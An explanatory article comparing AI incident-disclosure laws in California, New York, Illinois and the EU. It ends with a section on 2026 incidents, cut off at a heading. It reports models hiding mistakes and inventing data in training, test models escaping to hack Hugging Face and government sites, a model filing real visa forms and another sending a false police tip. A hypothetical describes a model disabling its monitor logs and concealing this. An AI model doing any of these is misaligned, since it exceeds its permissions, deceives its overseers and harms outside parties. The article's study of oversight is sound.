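# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety information to regulators and rivals, and its enforcement

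## What AI developers know about safety that others do not

Mandatory disclosure laws require companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to tell someone outside the company what they have learned about the dangers of those models. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, and lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power they use and their annual revenue. By December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all enacted duties to report to a regulator, though New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Bills before the US Congress would add federal duties. These laws exist because most of the evidence about what a frontier model can do, and how it has failed, is held by the company that built it.

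### What a developer learns during training, testing and internal use

A developer trains a model by adjusting its billions or trillions of internal parameters until it does well on a very large body of data. The developer chooses the data and the objective but does not choose each ability that results. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that overall performance tends to rise smoothly with more computing power and data, while particular skills can appear suddenly, and that nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do. The staff who run the training see such surprises first. They also see behaviour that they correct before anyone else uses the model. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that models had concealed mistakes and invented missing historical data during the training of its GPT-5.6 Sol, according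 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. It also runs red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems try to make the model misbehave. Outsiders can test a released model too, but only with its safeguards on. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the "helpful-only" versions that developers often keep for research, which comply with any request. Testing these versions gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards.

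Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to see. Companies use models for their own research and engineering, sometimes with permission to read private code or launch new training runs. When a company sells a model, user complaints, researchers' analyses and press coverage reveal some of its faults. Internal use produces none of these signals, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They also describe a circular problem in which an agency may need to know that a company has a powerful internal system before it can demand documents about it, but would learn of the system from those documents. In the United States, by contrast, nuclear regulators have inspectors on site.

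Outsiders cannot repeat the work either. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Researchers can learn a lot from models with publicly downloadable parameters, but studying one company's model does not show them what another company's staff saw in theirs.

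The developer's own knowledge has gaps as well. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites a researcher from the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States, working with non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, also found ways round them. A developer may therefore hold raw evidence whose importance somebody else would notice first, which is a reason for it to share more than its conclusions.

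AI developers appear to hold a large amount of unpublished evidence about safety. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These occurred in both internal testing and real use, and many remained unpublished, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). The total includes failed attempts to get past safeguards and misbehaviour that testers deliberately provoked, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. It is therefore a poor measure of danger, but a fair indication of how much the companies see that others do not.

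### Types of safety-relevant information

Safety-relevant information is what a developer knows about its models' dangers. It falls into five types, and a law that covers one type may not cover the others.

Incidents are the most familiar kind of safety information that developers hold. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word for any event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. They call an event that could have caused harm but did not a near miss. Near misses are worth treating separately because many reporting rules apply only once harm has occurred. The statutes use narrower terms, "critical safety incident" in California and New York and "serious incident" in the EU, and each statute defines its own term. If a model escapes from its test environment and damages nothing, that is a near miss in the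 ordinary sense, though a statute may classify it differently.

Dangerous-capability results are evidence that a model can do something hazardous, such as help make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or deceive its supervisors. They don't depend on an incident having occurred, and a developer may obtain them months before release, when no one outside the company has used the model.

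In an internal risk assessment, staff combine these results with assumptions about who will use the model, how determined an attacker might be and how well the defences will hold, then judge whether to release the model. Two companies with identical test scores could reach different judgements, so a reader cannot learn from the scores alone what a company believed when it released its model.

Information about safeguards covers the measures a developer has taken and whether they worked. Information about failures is often more valuable than information about successes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report cases where a safety procedure did not work or staff did not follow it. For models used internally, Charnock and colleagues would ask whether the developer has tested a model's ability to consistently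 fool its monitors, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

These types of safety information overlap with commercial information. A method for making a model follow instructions reliably, for example, is a safeguard that also helps make the product good. Kolt and colleagues concede that it is unclear who should receive the details in such cases.

### The public, the regulator and the rival

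Information can go to three recipients, and the law treats them differently because they can do different things with it.

When safety information is published, customers can choose another product, journalists and independent researchers can compare a company's promises with its record, and voters can press for stricter rules, but none of them can order a developer to change anything. Attackers can also use the published details of a weakness against the model, which is a good reason to publish some findings only in summary.

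Depending on its powers, a regulator may demand further documents, commission tests, require a correction or seek a penalty. It can also compare confidential reports from several companies and notice a pattern that none of them would see alone. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs security good enough to protect the material, the technical skill to understand it, legal authority and resources to act, and independence. An agency without these could receive an accurate warning and be unable to make good use of it.

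A warning about a failure can help rival frontier developers avoid it. They are likely to understand a technical account at once, and their models may well have the same flaw, since separately developed models can share vulnerabilities. But rivals are also the recipients most able to profit from any commercial detail in the warning. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose sharing information about training methods and forthcoming models only with governments, and information about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, independent experts and developers that contribute reports themselves. An incident report would describe the hazardous behaviour but omit the model's architecture and data.

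A confidential report to an agency gives the public no information to judge, and it leaves rivals exposed to the flaw unless somebody passes the lesson on. EU rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

### Why a developer may stay silent

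Company lawyers are likely to raise legal liability first as a reason not to disclose. A report that describes a danger can later serve as evidence that the company knew about it. It remains uncertain how existing liability law applies to general-purpose AI, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice. This uncertainty may make developers more reluctant to disclose, because their own reports could provide the evidence that links the harm to the design. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly.

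A regulator that offers safe harbours gives up part of its power to hold companies to account, because it forgives whatever they admit. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. The two aims require opposite designs, because people will not volunteer their errors to an office that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems for learning and punishment.

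Disclosure can harm a company's reputation even when it creates no legal liability. A company that reveals how little human supervision its internal models receive may attract criticism from people who assume that its competitors do better. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing only summaries can limit the damage, but they accept that nothing removes the risk that a regulator will object to the practice itself. Removing the company's name from a report gives limited protection, because the industry is so small that competitors may recognise the company from the tests described.

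Disclosure can also delay a release. A worrying result gives a regulator, a board member or a business customer grounds to ask for more testing, and a developer that waits risks losing market share to a less cautious one. A company under this pressure can call an ambiguous result inconclusive and leave it out without lying.

Finally, a report may help a competitor. Logs of real incidents can expose details of an unreleased model, and figures on how a company divides its computing power can reveal that a new model is in training. Some of this material may qualify as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that reports while others do not gives away information and also looks more dangerous than companies with just as much to report.

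Still, openness has some benefits for companies. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company that discloses its practices can earn the trust of governments and customers, and that outside scrutiny may catch a problem before it leads to an accident or an enforcement case. These benefits are greatest for flattering information and for incidents that would become public anyway, and smallest for near misses that only the company knows about.

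The separate motives share an underlying problem, which is that the developer bears the burden of a report while others get most of the benefit. Suppose that by filing a report a developer loses 10 units through delay and embarrassment, gains 2 units of useful advice, and spares other companies and the public 50 units of harm. Filing produces a net gain of 42 units overall but leaves the developer 8 units worse off. Many harms from AI do fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and when those harms are also slow or hard to trace, the developer has even less reason to count them. Each company might prefer that all companies report rather than none, because it would receive the others' warnings, and still prefer to keep its own findings private. This is the main argument for making disclosure mandatory. Whether the penalties in current law are large enough to outweigh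 the developer's loss of 8 units is a separate question for economic models of deterrence.

### From voluntary commitments to legal duties

A voluntary commitment is a promise whose terms the company sets and can usually change. OpenAI adopted one in September 2026, after announcing in July that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Asianet Newsable, any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases may take longer. The timetable is quick, but OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and which timetable applies. Companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such episodes (Fischer and Presta 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Even a voluntary statement can have legal effects, because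 the US Federal Trade Commission may pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

A legal duty to disclose applies whether or not the company agrees, and it usually begins with an event that the law defines. If an event falls outside that definition, the developer may not have to disclose anything. According to CNA's September 2026 explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no general US law requires AI companies to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

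AI companies and policy researchers disagree about how far legal duties should replace voluntary commitments, especially for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, prefers voluntary channels for reporting them. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad triggers for mandatory reporting would overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble with one another. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, including those that occur in training and internal use. Experience with voluntary systems favours GovAI's position. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting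 in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The Forum's warning about volume still deserves weight, because companies are counting episodes in the tens of thousands.

The move from pledges to law took about two years. In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to give the government the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024, with a duty to report serious incidents, and twenty companies signed further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul that May. California's legislature then passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able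 to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a narrower law, S.B. 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's S.B. 315 in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the pattern to what the bills required, because the most demanding state proposals failed and the ones close to what companies already did became law.

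Unlike the pledges, these laws let a court or agency respond to a breach, with three main kinds of remedy. A civil penalty is money that a court or agency orders a violator to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. A declaratory judgment is a ruling that states what the law requires of the parties without ordering them to do anything.

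## Reporting duties to regulators now in law

Only two of the four reporting duties apply in December 2026. The EU's rules for the most powerful models have applied since August 2025, and California's S.B. 53 was in force by January 2026. Illinois's S.B. 315 and New York's RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws share most of their wording, so it is easiest to learn California's first and then see where the other two differ. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three appear to be deliberately coordinated. The EU's rules have different triggers and deadlines, and also give the regulator a large standing file on each model.

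### California

S.B. 53 identifies frontier developers by computing power. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. All three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, largely regardless of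 where the developer is located.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only "large" ones must also send the state regular summaries of risk from their internal use of models. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and only have to report incidents. It would not face the statute's civil penalty for failing to report them, because that penalty applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

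Computing power is a rough guide to danger. A developer that achieves the same abilities with few enough operations to stay below the threshold has no duty to report on the model, though the statute encourages it to. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

The event that triggers a report is a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

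- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or changing or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

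The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

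These definitions set a high bar. On a natural reading, harm from a catastrophic risk becomes reportable only after an event on that scale has happened. The thresholds for stolen weights and loss of control are lower, but still require at least one injury. Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has been harmed. That trigger excludes deception that testers set out to provoke, which is sensible given how much of it companies record. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does, usually before anyone outside knows about the event.

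A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Neither deadline applies to a dangerous situation that does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

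The report can be brief. Cal OES's reporting form must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute does not require an analysis of the cause, the model's logs or a plan to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but does not have to. The short form makes it easier to report quickly, but officials who want to know why a safeguard failed will have to ask the developer.

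Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the state Attorney General may pass reports to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The codified reporting provisions, as published by Counsel Stack, set no deadline for the review and give Cal OES no power to order a developer to fix anything. They also exempt the reports from the state's public records law.

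The public and rival developers will therefore learn about incidents mainly through an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the Governor. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. Because so few companies are above the threshold, Cal OES may be able to publish little without revealing which company had an incident.

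Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. This duty partly addresses the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, in which an agency cannot ask about a system that it does not know exists. However, the developer writes the summary, and the duty covers "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Having made no assessment is harder to justify because large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage the risks of internal use.

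### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were broad and not specific enough. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amendments replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million, and defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in almost the same words. The law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, except for academic research at the state's accredited universities. In late October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section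 1421* still listed 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

New York's deadline is 72 hours, a fifth of California's. California's deadline runs from the developer "discovering" the incident, and a company still investigating could argue that it has not discovered anything yet. New York's runs from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The second test limits how long a company can delay by keeping its investigation open. However, the statute joins the two tests with "or" and does not add "whichever is earlier", so a developer might claim the later date. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of the reasonable-belief test, and a regulator would probably resist it. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the four items in the report are the same as California's.

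Developers' reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator for banks and insurers. The office must review the reports and may send them to other government bodies. It must also consider sending them to the state Attorney General, who can sue for penalties. From 2028 it must produce an annual report that includes anonymised incident information and any changes it recommends to the law.

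New York's office will have more influence than Cal OES over what developers report. Cal OES has no general power to make rules under S.B. 53, whereas New York's office may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act and may consider adding reporting requirements. The Act's examples include information about what happened after an incident, plans for sharing information, and direct delivery of companies' safety frameworks. The office could therefore expand the thin four-item report without new legislation. Developers must also submit internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the developer specifies the alternative.

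New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names the company, its offices, its principal owners and three people who will answer official inquiries. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other material information changes. From the statement, the office learns whom it supervises and whom to call, but nothing about the models' dangers. Developers also share the cost of running the office, and their fees pay for staff to read the reports. Of the three states, New York comes closest to giving a government recipient the legal authority and resources that Kolt and colleagues wanted, though the office has not yet received a mandatory report.

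### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed S.B. 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act uses the same thresholds and the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and New York. A frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred. Illinois omits New York's alternative of counting from a formal determination, which leaves less room for argument about when the 72 hours begin. The 24-hour rule also applies in Illinois.

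Each report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short statement of what happened, and the state's reporting form must also record whether the incident involved internal use. Reports go to two recipients at once: the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the state Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, so a developer that reports an incident informs the office that could sue it. In New York and California, the first recipient decides whether to pass the report on. Wei and Heim's warning that people do not volunteer mistakes to an office that may fine them therefore applies most strongly to Illinois, although failing to report there violates the Act.

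Both offices must review developers' reports, and either may send them to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The emergency agency must publish its first annual report by 1 January 2029, a year after New York's and two years after California's. Every three months, or on another schedule the agency agrees to, large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also file a disclosure statement like the one New York requires and renew it every year.

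Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has met the Act's requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted material. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both state offices.

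The audit adds an outside view of information that otherwise comes only from the developer. An auditor could check whether the developer's internal-use summaries reflect the assessments it made, and could find that it made none. But on its face, the audit requirement does not cover the incident-reporting section, so the Act does not expressly require an auditor to look for incidents that the developer failed to report.

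### Federal substitutes for the state reports

All three state laws allow a developer to satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will comply with the federal rule meets the state duty as long as it does so, and breaking the federal rule violates state law. The federal rule need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports. New York avoids this by requiring developers that use the federal route to send its office a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois will accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

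No federal statute yet imposes such reporting duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in mid-2026. The draft would have required reports to a federal AI standards centre within 15 days and barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and says the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

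### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. Its safety duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR wrote for staff at AI companies, these duties bind any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test.

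Under Article 55 of the Act, a company must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines in days, which the Act does not. It is the safety chapter of a code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that independent experts drafted to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, and Meta has declined. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

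The Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A signatory must file its initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

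The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm, or contributed to it indirectly, is enough. The Code allows later filing only in exceptional circumstances.

The European triggers are much lower than the American ones. One death that a model indirectly caused can require a report, even if a person was directing the model throughout, and a serious cybersecurity breach can require one even if nobody was hurt. The European triggers are also vaguer. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway. For example, the reporting measures set no amount at which property damage becomes "serious", whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. A company that wants to report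 little can exploit this vagueness, while a cautious one may report events that the AI Office has no use for.

European reports must also contain more, and companies submit them in stages. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must add a root cause analysis that includes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe any related patterns, such as data on near misses. The state laws do not require the information added in the final report, which would help engineers prevent a repeat.

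Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as police and press reports, social media and research papers. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report a problem. They must keep the records for at least five years.

### What the AI Office can see without an incident

The AI Office also receives material before anything goes wrong. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version at once. The report must also describe developments that change the overall risk, such as a new training technique or written reasoning that has become harder for people to read. Some of this information is commercially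 valuable, but only national security law can justify redactions in the office's copy, whereas the state laws let developers redact trade secrets from their published reports.

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Examples in the Code include serious incidents and near misses involving the same or a similar model. For the company's most capable models on the market, an update is normally due at least every six months. The AI Office must receive each update within five business days of the company's internal approval. A near miss that falls short of a serious incident can therefore still reach the regulator through the Model Report. This route is slower and less certain than an incident report, because the company first judges whether the near miss has undermined its justification and then has only to complete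 the update within a "reasonable amount of time".

On request, signatories must also hand over a detailed description of the model's architecture, its integration into other products, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. They must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The office can ask for evidence of the main decisions in the company's risk assessment and the reasons for them. Signatories therefore have to be able to produce their internal risk assessments, whereas California receives only summaries.

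These requests became legally enforceable only recently. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Code consists of commitments by companies, so it sets no timetable for the AI Office to review incident reports and does not provide for an annual summary like those in the three states.

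### The four regimes compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Developers of models at or above 10^25 operations deployed in the EU |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
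| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm (Code) |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Contents | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use or not | Same | Same | Harm, chain of events and response; root cause later |
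| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Recipient's role | Review; may pass on; annual report from 2027 | Review; may pass on; may add rules; annual report from 2028 | Review; may pass on; annual report from 2029 | May request documents and model access |
| Regular filings | Internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries; disclosure statement | Internal-use summaries; disclosure statement; audit report from 2028 | Model Reports and updates |

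The differences in what triggers a report matter more than the differences in deadline. Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan an attack that wrecks a power station beyond repair, kills two people and causes $200 million of damage. If the developer had signed the Code, it would have two days to report to the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. It would probably not have to report in any of the three states, because the damage is far below the catastrophic threshold, a person was in control throughout, and nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model.

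Suppose that, during a company's own research, a model switches off its monitors' logs and hides this from them. Nobody is hurt, but staff conclude that the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the model is above the computing threshold, the company would have 15 days to report in California and, from January 2027, 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In the EU, it would not have to file an incident report unless the event amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. If it had already released a similar model, it might have to update that model's report.

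A developer that operates in all four jurisdictions will therefore need two reporting tests, one for the states and one for the EU. Once an event meets the state test, reporting it to all three states takes little extra work, because the same four facts satisfy each of them and the company can file every report within 72 hours. In practice, California benefits from the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois, because a company that has already reported to those states has little to gain by waiting another 12 days to report to Cal OES.

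## The 2026 model escapes and the gaps they showed

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI announced the breach even though California's law did not require it to, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. More disclosures followed over the next three months. Together with OpenAI's announcement, they are the first real evidence of what the new reporting duties catch and what they miss.

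### Who learned of the incidents, and when

Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion first. OpenAI followed five days later, on 21 July according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, so its staff expected the models to attack something, but not another company. The test used an unreleased model, so no customer could have noticed a fault in it. OpenAI investigated voluntarily. GovAI says the investigation produced concrete lessons, but its limited scope left important questions unanswered.

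Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Anthropic's July disclosure concerned three outside organisations. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed further cases in September of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

Anthropic's October disclosures were stranger because they involved ordinary tasks and no hacking. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and filled in the real form. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them, and the department said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported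 the episode to the government.

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

A short reporting deadline would have done little to help the police, because most of the delay was in detection. Every deadline now in law starts when the developer discovers an incident, becomes aware of it or has reason to believe it happened, and Anthropic did not know about the tip until late September. Its notice may even have met California's 15-day deadline, counted from then. The EU's Code of Practice at least addresses slow detection by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and press reports.

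### Why California did not require a report

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). S.B. 53 requires a report when any one of four triggers is met, and applying each trigger to the breach shows which words excluded it. This assumes that both models were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, since the law would not otherwise have covered them.

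*Access to model weights.* Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Here, OpenAI's models entered another company's systems, which is different from an outsider gaining access to OpenAI's weights.

*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The breach resembles the catastrophic risks listed in the statute, which include a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. But its harm falls far short of the threshold, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that no incident disclosed by the leading companies had caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths.

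OpenAI lost control of two models in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The statute does not define "loss of control", but it counts only a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Without that condition the breach would probably have been reportable, so this provision came closest to covering it.

*Deception of the developer.* This is the only trigger that leaves room for argument. It requires that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Leaving a test environment is not necessarily deception, though hiding activity from staff would come closer, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had run a months-long breakout before the hack. The trigger also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and a lawyer could argue that the exclusion therefore does not cover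 deception. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model breaking into a well-defended company unaided is some evidence of that, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge, and state officials did not treat the breach as reportable.

The October episodes more clearly fall outside the definition. Nobody was hurt, no model weights were transferred, and a stray visa form does not indicate a catastrophe. The false police tip was still a near miss in the ordinary sense, because officers who believed it might have confronted an innocent person.

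New York and Illinois use almost the same definition, so their laws would have the same results from 1 January 2027. Their 72-hour deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53, has said that Governor Newsom should have signed S.B. 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has a point on reporting, because S.B. 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Those incidents included a model acting on its own initiative, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. To justify not reporting a breach during a hacking test, OpenAI would have had to argue that the breach did not raise that risk.

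### OpenAI's notice to the European Union

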